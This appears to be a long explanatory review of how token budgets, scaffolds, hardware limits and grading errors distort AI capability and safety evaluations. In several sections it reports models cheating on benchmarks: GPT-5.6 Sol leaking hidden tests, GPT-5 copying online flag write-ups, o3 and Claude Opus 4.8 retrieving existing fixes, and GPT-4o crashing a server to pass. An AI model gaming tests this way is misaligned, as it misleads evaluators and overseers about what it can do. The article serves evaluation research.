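Feedback explains much of the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam, where removing it cut the gain from a larger budget by almost half and the gain from resubmission by more than half. It doesn't explain the gain from a larger budget on FrontierMath, which was almost the same without feedback. On SWE-Bench Pro, feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success, but most of the gain from resubmission remained without it.

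The table also shows that allowing only one answer can lower scores more than a tight token budget does. On Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, larger budgets added very little, while letting models resubmit without feedback added 8 to 13 points.

Even the runs without feedback had some help from the answer key, because the grader counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. The model never had to choose its best one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct repair kept it, so the gain there seems to be real.

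Another problem is that GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, graded the HealthBench answers. The researchers checked its marks on answers where two stronger models roughly agreed. On a scale where a perfect answer gets 1, its marks differed from the stronger models' by more than 0.2 about 35 percent of the time. Marks were too high about as often as they were too low, so McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out. They do in an average, but the highest of several marks is more likely to be one that is too high, so part of HealthBench's 12.7 points may be luck.

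On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 22 of 184 correct ones. Those scores were therefore probably a little too low, for a reason unrelated to the budget.

Feedback is much less artificial in hacking, because an intruder can tell without an answer key whether a password works. AISI ran its hacking tests only with feedback, so there is no direct comparison between scores with and without it.

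### What do the extra points cost?

In March 2026, AISI published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on hacking tests it had run alongside the security company Irregular. AISI reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points, as Greenblatt had found when he sampled more programs for ARC puzzles. It gives the example of a model that scores 5 percent with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. If the trend continued, the next 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens.

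*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) describes a similar pattern for four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving, but after a certain point, continuing a run no longer improved results faster than starting new, independent runs.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Using ten runs raised the average from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63 to 65 percent on FrontierMath, where GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Splitting the budget into many short attempts can therefore understate what a strong model can do on tasks that need a long series of steps.

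Even at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a single run cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The cost adds up, though, because a reliable test needs many tasks and several runs of each.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the *cost per success*, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten runs at $2 each produce one success, ten at $10 produce eight, and ten at $40 produce nine. The costs per success are $20, $12.50 and about $44. The $10 budget has the lowest cost per success, but it produces one fewer success than the $40 budget. Choosing it is reasonable for estimating what most users would pay for, but a safety test also has to consider attackers who would pay more.

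### The Last Ones

The strongest evidence that a limit can hide an ability comes from The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that Linus Folkerts and colleagues at AISI and Irregular described in 2026. The network has about 20 computers, according to The Decoder. The agent starts without a password and must steal login details, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

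Counting steps makes the test more informative than scoring it pass or fail. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16 steps, but would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test.

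No model that AISI tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, as it did for some older models, it would have reported that Mythos Preview couldn't complete it. The model's average was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even the average of 22 steps may have been too low.

A later version of Mythos Preview leveled off before the token limit, at a high average that was still short of full completion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also leveled off, but at a low average. McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability, so more tokens would probably not have changed its result much.

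Newer results are higher, but they don't show the effect of the budget alone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts. The open-weight model Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed it in one of ten.

### How AISI changed its view

AISI once had good reason to use modest budgets. Earlier models often lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly cost more without succeeding more often. This began to change with models released around November 2025. In tests AISI published in March 2026, about 8 percent of its hacking tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

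AISI had also estimated time horizons for hacking tasks, at an 80 percent success rate, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. For the best current models, raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the set, which AISI gives as 12 hours.

The token budget also changes how fast models seem to be improving. The Decoder reports that, for models from the past year, the time horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days with the smaller budget and every 40 to 50 days with the larger one. AISI's earlier and better-known estimate was 4.7 months. That estimate also used the smaller budget, 2.5 million tokens, but covered models since late 2024, so the budget can't explain most of the difference between 4.7 months and 40 to 50 days.

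By December 2026, even 50 million tokens would have been too few for Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. The network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

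GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A limit of 50 million tokens would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a one-day timeout would have turned at least half of its successes into failures too.

### Memory and time limits

The computer an agent works on can also limit its score. Anthropic noticed this when its Terminal-Bench results didn't match the official leaderboard and up to 6 percent of tasks were failing because of errors in the test environment. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down a task the moment it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it briefly.

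In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the company describes running the same Claude model with six levels of resources, from the recommended amount to no limit. It found that:

- With up to three times the recommended resources, environment errors fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent, but the score didn't change significantly. Most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway.
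- From three times the recommended resources to no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. The agent could now use methods that needed more memory.
- In total, removing the limit raised the score by 6 points.

In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some language models begin by installing a standard set of Python packages. This works on a large computer but uses up the memory on a small one before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and succeed on both.

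The strict limit can be fair for testing how well an agent works on a small computer. But the resulting score understates programming ability, because few programmers would accept a computer that can't install ordinary packages.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Chance can move a score by more than that. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of differences under 3 points between models unless the test setups are known to match.

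How much a model can do before a timeout depends on how fast its host responds. In 15 minutes, a model that writes 50 tokens per second can produce 45,000 tokens, and the same model on a host twice as fast can produce 90,000. Anthropic has noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it hasn't measured the effect. McFadyen and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting tokens instead of total time and rerunning any attempt in which a single response took more than 90 minutes.

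## Have safety evaluators had to raise their own estimates?

Yes, although evaluators have also had to lower some estimates. In January 2026 the evaluation group METR revised its tests, and its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, and its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20 percent. AISI also raised its time horizon estimates for hacking tasks after allowing models larger token budgets.

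An understated score does the most harm when a company uses it to argue that a model is safe to release. The company may then release a dangerous model without safeguards, whereas an overstated score may lead it to add safeguards the model didn't need. A reassuring result also gives people little reason to test again.

Anthropic sorts models into AI Safety Levels, and higher levels require stronger safeguards. It used internal evidence to decide that Claude Opus 4 did not pass the autonomy threshold for level 4, according to METR's (2025) review of one of the company's risk reports. Anthropic shared this evidence with METR but hadn't published it, so other researchers couldn't check whether a better scaffold would have changed any test results in it.

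A dangerous model can also look harmless when a test counts its refusals as failures, as AISI found in the hacking test that Kirgis and colleagues cite. An attacker who got around the refusals would have a more capable model than the score suggested.

### How METR tries to avoid low scores

METR usually reports time horizons at a 50 percent success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff test a new model:

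1. They try it on a small set of development tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it, and fix failures that seem to come from the setup.
2. They run it on a larger, separate set of tasks, six times per task. Adjusting the scaffold on these tasks would risk making the score too high.
3. They check whether the model had enough tokens, and search the logs for shortcuts. Several people review the suspicious runs.
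4. They fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time each task takes a person.

The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. It deals with several causes of low scores from earlier cases, including unsuitable scaffolds and small budgets, but it can still miss faults in the tasks. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Any broken tasks among those GPT-5 always failed count as ordinary failures when METR fits the curve.

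### The revised tests of January 2026

METR (2026) announced a new version of its test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. Its staff had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. They generally changed or removed a task because its description was confusing, it was easy to pass by a shortcut, or its grading had errors. They then estimated the time horizons of several older models again:

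| Model | Old suite (minutes) | Revised suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |

METR attributes these changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance, with a small share due to new evaluation software. It thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. So although no newer model is responsible for the changes, they don't show that the old suite understated GPT-5 by 76 minutes. METR doesn't report how much of the rise came from repairing faulty tasks, so this is weaker evidence of an understated score than the regraded answers on CORE-Bench.

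The estimates are also very uncertain. GPT-5's 95 percent confidence interval on the old suite ran from 68 to 281 minutes, which includes the new estimate of 214.

The revision had a larger effect on forecasts. Because older models' estimates fell and newer models' rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Over two years, the time horizon would grow about 21-fold at the old rate and about 48-fold at the new one. A developer that planned its safeguards around the old rate would have much less time than it expected.

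### Tasks that penalized models for following instructions

According to Anthropic, the instructions for some of METR's tasks gave a score to reach, but agents got credit only for exceeding it. Suppose an agent is told to write a program that wins 80 out of 100 games against a fixed opponent. It stops when its program wins 80, as the instructions allow, and fails because passing requires at least 81. Another agent ignores the target, keeps working until its program wins 85, and passes.

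Models such as Claude lost points for doing what the task asked, while models that ignored the stated goal scored higher. This fault is especially awkward in a safety test because it makes the model that follows instructions most closely look the least capable.

The same fault probably explains why METR understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16 percent on HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's tasks. Kirgis and colleagues don't say whether the 16 percent is a difference in the share of runs that succeeded or in the time horizon, and the two can change by quite different amounts.

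METR first estimated Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 113 minutes. Its January 2026 announcement lists 122 minutes for the model on the old suite, 8 percent more. If the 16 percent referred to the time horizon, the correction alone should have raised the estimate to at least 131 minutes. The percentage may therefore measure something else, or other changes may have canceled part of the gain.

The original grading must have understated what any affected model could do, because accepting the score that the instructions asked for can only turn failures into passes. The size of the error is much less clear.

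### The statistical mistake of March 2026

A mistake in METR's curve fitting made some results too high and others too low. METR estimates the chance *p* that a model completes a task that takes a person time *t* as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. METR fits *h* and β to the model's successes and failures.

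Until 3 March 2026, the program also applied a penalty for large values of β, a technique called *regularization*. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, explains that this made every curve slightly too flat. An invented model that completes 70 percent of three-hour tasks shows the effect:

| | β = 1 (steeper) | β = 0.8 (flatter) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on three-hour tasks | 70% | 70% |
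| 50 percent time horizon | 7 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 80 percent time horizon | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1 hour 32 minutes |

Both curves give the same success rate for three-hour tasks, but the flatter one drops below 80 percent at a shorter task length and reaches 50 percent at a longer one. The mistake therefore raised strong models' 50 percent time horizons and generally lowered all models' 80 percent time horizons. When METR fixed it, the better-known 50 percent figures for recent models fell by up to 20 percent, leaving Claude Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours. The 80 percent figures generally rose, because the mistake had understated them.

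Failing easy tasks can also lengthen a model's 50 percent time horizon, because it flattens the curve. Opus 4.6 failed a few tasks that should have been very easy. When METR recalculated the results as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent time horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. A broken five-minute task could therefore make a very capable model's 50 percent time horizon too long. Of the models METR tested this way, only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop, probably because its time horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks.

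### How much do corrections of 16 or 20 percent matter?

These revisions are small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimates. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the strongest models. With a factor-of-two error, the true value behind an estimate of 12 hours could be anywhere from 6 to 24 hours.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. About 15 percent of the tasks are public, and when METR left them out, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench tasks. METR thinks the high RE-Bench scores are probably genuine,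 so leaving out the public tasks doesn't necessarily make the estimate more accurate.

Estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's data, notes that METR used an expert's estimate for 29 percent of the tasks because too few people had completed them. The revised suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. METR calculates that 80 percent of the expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. Because the estimates are noisy, the tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length somebody overestimated. METR thinks that correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's 50 percent time horizon by 25 to 40 percent.

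Most of the other reasonable methods METR tried also lowered recent models' 50 percent figures, though many raised the 80 percent ones. The headline numbers for the strongest models of early 2026 were therefore probably too high, if anything. But a safety argument that relies on a model having a short time horizon should still hold at the top of the confidence interval, because the true value could be that high.

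A short time horizon on one kind of task is also poor evidence of how a model will do on another. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by sight than on software and research tasks, partly because the models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. Someone who tested only this kind of computer use could badly underestimate a model's ability to write software.

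### When the tests are too easy

By 2026 METR had another reason to worry about low estimates, because its suite contained no task longer than about 30 hours. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Grading added more uncertainty. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

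METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

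These low results are better evidence about current models in METR's setup than about what those models could never do, which limits how far they support the view that AI isn't close to automating AI research. People judged the evaluations that the models designed, so an overly strict answer key can't explain the results. But a different prompt or scaffold might still produce something useful, as Huang and Yang's loop did for olympiad proofs.

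### A higher figure than the system card gave

Evaluators can also raise an estimate because they have seen newer models. METR did this in November 2026, when it examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

Anthropic had published its own estimates in *system cards*, the reports it releases with new models. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's commentary on METR's findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR then worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October and arrived at 1.9 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This figure compares progress since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

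METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Nobody had retested an old model and found that it could do more. The 95 percent confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, also includes the earlier figure of 1.7.

The revision still matters for safety decisions because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, from her reading of the report and the policy, the company seems to have crossed it already. An estimate based only on released models can be out of date by the time a company publishes it, even if the tests were sound.

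METR warned that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't easily judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

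## When is the low score right, or the higher one wrong?

A low score is probably about right if a serious second attempt barely changes it. METR found this when it ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in their developers' own scaffolds. A higher score is wrong if the model looked up the answers or tricked the grader. Some higher scores are accurate but measure the scaffold more than the model.

### Second attempts that found little

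METR makes most of its time horizon measurements with two scaffolds. One is a simple loop based on ReAct, which Palisade had used for its hacking agent. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, while other copies propose and rate actions. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action.

Some readers distrust METR's results because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR compared these scaffolds with its own:

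| Model | METR's scaffold | Maker's scaffold | Token budget | How often the maker's scaffold came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% |

For the last column, METR drew many random samples from its results and recalculated both time horizons for each one, a method called bootstrapping. A clearly better scaffold would come out ahead in nearly every sample. Claude Code came out ahead in about half of them and Codex in fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant.

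METR also looked for faults that might have put the makers' scaffolds at a disadvantage. It read logs from tasks where they did much worse, found that the grader had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and corrected those scores. It worried most about the token budget, because Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code hadn't clearly leveled off. METR reran that test with a budget of 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

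This is good evidence that METR's usual scaffolds weren't greatly lowering these two models' scores, but it doesn't rule out a moderate gain from other scaffolds. METR's estimates have wide margins of error, and it didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may suit Codex better. GPT-5 also sometimes ended its work in Codex by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. People mostly use scaffolds like Codex interactively, whereas METR's tasks involve no human help.

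The result also doesn't carry over to other tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks on CORE-Bench Hard after a switch to Claude Code.

### A mixed result on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on five models. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 139 questions at two levels of difficulty and planned three attempts at each. Besides ReAct, the study included:

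- a planner-actor-rater scaffold, in which the model plays three roles, dividing up the task, doing the parts and reviewing the progress; and
- a planner-then-executor scaffold, in which the model writes a plan without using tools, then starts afresh and carries it out.

The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold. It leaves out runs affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's web tool:

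| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The choice of scaffold made little difference to GPT-5.5's score on these questions, so even its lowest score was close to the best it could do with any of the three scaffolds. Chance alone would produce a gap of a few points between the best and worst of three scores, because that gap can't be negative.

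Opus 4.7, by contrast, scored 56 percent on the harder questions with ReAct and 84 percent with the planner-actor-rater scaffold. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. Among the Claude models, that was true on the easier questions but not on the harder ones.

The 28-point gap may be overstated. About 18 percent of Opus 4.7's planner-actor-rater runs on the harder questions didn't finish, nearly all because of the web tool fault. Counting those runs as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. Leaving them out is fairer, but it could inflate the score if questions that require fetching web pages are harder than the rest.

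The structure of the scaffold may not be the cause either. ReAct had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds and no text editor. The other two had identical tools, and in Starace's statistical model, Opus 4.7 has nearly the same advantage over ReAct with each of them. Better tools could therefore explain much of the gain. The ReAct score would still understate what Opus 4.7 can do, but to fix that, testers would need to change the tools instead of adding a planner.

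Starace turned off extended reasoning for every model to save money, so all of these scores may be lower than the models could achieve. But the answers to the questions are public, which could have raised the scores if the models had seen them in training.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with ReAct. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

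METR calculated the model's 50 percent time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

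Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds honestly in four runs, fails honestly in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if the tester drops those runs, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The runs in which it cheated don't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so 40 percent may be too low and 70 percent may be too high.

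Dropping the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a high estimate, which is why the middle figure has such a wide interval.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models, but based that judgment on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

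### Answers from the internet and the code's history

Agents can also get a high score by looking up the answer instead of solving the task. Hamin and Edelman report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used an AI tool to search its old test logs for cheating. People then confirmed each case of successful cheating.

CAISI found that GPT-5 had succeeded in three attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past contests, by using solutions posted online. In one, it downloaded a write-up, searched it for text formatted like a flag (the string that counts as the answer) and submitted what it found. OpenAI's o3 did this once. On two SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 read a newer version of the software, in which developers had already fixed the problem it was supposed to solve.

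On CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a known flaw, GPT-4o sent a server endless random data until it stopped responding. The grader counted this as a success, much as the grader in Meta's tests had accepted an easy, unintended crash.

These cases had little effect on most of CAISI's scores. It found successful cheating of the kinds it reported in at least 0.1 to 0.3 percent of logs on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, and at least 4.8 percent on CVE-Bench. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, but none succeeded.

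Looking up answers had a much larger effect on SWE-bench Pro. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that the programming-tool company Cursor used an AI agent to audit the logs. Cursor found that in 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs at the maximum setting, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. According to the website gmagazine, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent when Cursor removed its access to the code's saved history and restricted its internet use.

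Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its successes, but blocking lookup lowered its score by only 14 points. If both figures describe the same runs, it retrieved the fix on about 55 percent of all tasks and worked it out on about 32 percent. With lookup blocked, it solved 73 percent. Assuming it again solved the tasks it had worked out itself, it could therefore solve about three quarters of the tasks it had looked up.

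Counting every lookup as a failure would have given Opus 4.8 about 32 percent, much further from 73 than the inflated 87. Blocking the shortcut and rerunning the test is better than either way of counting the old runs.

Even the 73 percent may be a little low, because a model may be able to pass some of SWE-bench Pro's broken tasks only by copying the original fix. Cursor also sells products that compete with Anthropic's, although gmagazine reports that Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, dropped further, by 20.7 points.

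Closing one loophole may not stop a model from cheating. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI developer Poolside, describes a similar problem. Poolside's model had found reference solutions in the saved history of SWE-bench Pro's tasks. After the company removed that history, its staff found further kinds of cheating, some of which they couldn't prevent by repairing the benchmark alone.

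The evidence is also mixed on whether better models cheat more. Cursor found more cheating in newer models, according to gmagazine. But The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat in hacking tests. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, and AISI thinks they depend heavily on how a company trains its models.

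### When the scaffold contains the answer

A higher score can also be legitimate without showing much about the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (August 2026), Qian, Zhao and colleagues had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers used four tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want.

Each strong model received 195 sample questions with answers and a way to call GPT-5.4-mini. It wrote a scaffold, tried it on the samples, studied the mistakes and revised it, usually over about five rounds. A person then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions. GPT-5.4-mini's weights never changed:

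| Setup for GPT-5.4-mini | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 48.8 |
| Scaffold written by GPT-5.4-mini itself (average) | 68.1 |
| All the automatically written scaffolds (average) | 76.3 |
| Best scaffold, written by GPT-5.5 | 91.2 |
| Scaffold designed by people | 93.9 |

The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9 percent with the plain prompt, so a good scaffold helped more than a better model did.

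Much of the gain came from ordinary code that answered questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini. In an invented example, Ana leaves her keys in a drawer, Ben moves them to a shelf, and the question is where Ana will look. If all the stories follow this pattern, a program can answer without understanding them. It can search the text for a statement that Ana saw the move, then choose "shelf" if it finds one and "drawer" if it doesn't.

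On BigToM, the test whose questions are most like this, code or fixed rules answered 94 percent of questions on average. Across the runs with this information, scaffolds that used code for more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. In one run, a scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.9 percent, but code answered practically all the questions in all four tests, so almost none of that score came from GPT-5.4-mini.

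Qian and colleagues conclude that scaffolding "does not replace raw reasoning capability; it reallocates it". The strong model does the reasoning once, when it writes the scaffold, and the weak model handles the rest. In the dispute over Greenblatt's ARC result, GPT-4o had at least written the programs itself.

The plain-prompt score was probably still too low. On one test with two options per question, GPT-5.4-mini scored 41.2 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. It may have given some answers in a form the grader couldn't read, or overlooked whether a question asked for the most or the least likely option. All the scaffolds controlled the answer format, and most also accounted for which option was being asked for. The scaffold GPT-5.4-mini wrote itself added 19 points without a stronger model's help, though writing a program from solved examples is a different task from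 answering each question.

Scaffolds can also lower scores. Scaffolds written by five strong models raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average from 76.1 percent to 87.1 percent. But its score fell in 9 of the 20 combinations of scaffold writer and test, mostly on tests where it had already done well.

### Tuning on the test

When someone tries many scaffolds on the same tasks and reports the best score, that score is partly luck. Suppose five scaffolds each have an 80 percent chance of solving any task, and their results are independent. The best of the five would typically score about 88 percent on 36 tasks, the number Wei and colleagues used in their hacking tests, and about 83 percent on 195 tasks.

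The usual protection is to tune the scaffold on one set of tasks and report its score on another. For GPT-5.4-mini's scaffolds, the best score on the 195 samples was on average only 2.1 points above the score on the full set of 3,900 questions, so luck explains little of the gain. The samples seem to be part of the full set, because the four tests contain exactly 3,900 questions in total, but this overlap could have added only about half a point to the best score.

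Held-out questions don't protect against a shortcut that works on the whole benchmark. A rule about whether Ana saw the keys move works just as well on new questions from the same template. Qian and colleagues don't consider this cheating, since finding such patterns was part of the strong model's job. But the score doesn't show how the system would do on a story written differently. A better check is to use tasks from a new source, as MathArena did with Huang and Yang's olympiad code.

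### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

Even a correct pass can make a model's work look better than it is. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change.

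The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore treated 68 percent as a perfect score, so a model whose changes won approval 34 percent of the time would score 50. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to accept.

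The test score overstates how much usable code the agents produced, because some of the rejected changes were badly written or broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. But the maintainers' score probably understates what the same models could produce after a review. Each model had one attempt, without the chance a human developer normally gets to respond to comments. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems.

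### How to check a higher score

A tester who gets a higher score than the published one can do several things to find out what caused the difference:

- Use the same version of the model, and first try to reproduce the old score with the old setup.
- Give the old and new scaffolds the same number of attempts and the same token budget.
- Report results on tasks that nobody used to improve the scaffold, preferably from a new source.
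- Run the scaffold with a weaker model, or count how many answers come from code alone. If the score hardly changes with a weaker model, most of the credit belongs to the scaffold.
- Read the logs of successes as well as failures, to catch shortcuts like those on CORE-Bench.
- Block any shortcut and run the test again.

Publishing the logs lets other people do some of this work later. NIST, the agency that includes CAISI, notes that public logs allowed SWE-bench users to measure how much the saved code histories had affected the leaderboard.

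Suppose a model has a published score of 40 percent, and a later test with a new scaffold and a new budget gives 70 percent. With the new budget, the old scaffold scores 50 percent. After the tester corrects grading errors in both runs and stops the model from looking up answers, the old scaffold scores 55 percent and the new one 65 percent. The published score was 25 points too low, but the new scaffold accounts for only 10 of those points.
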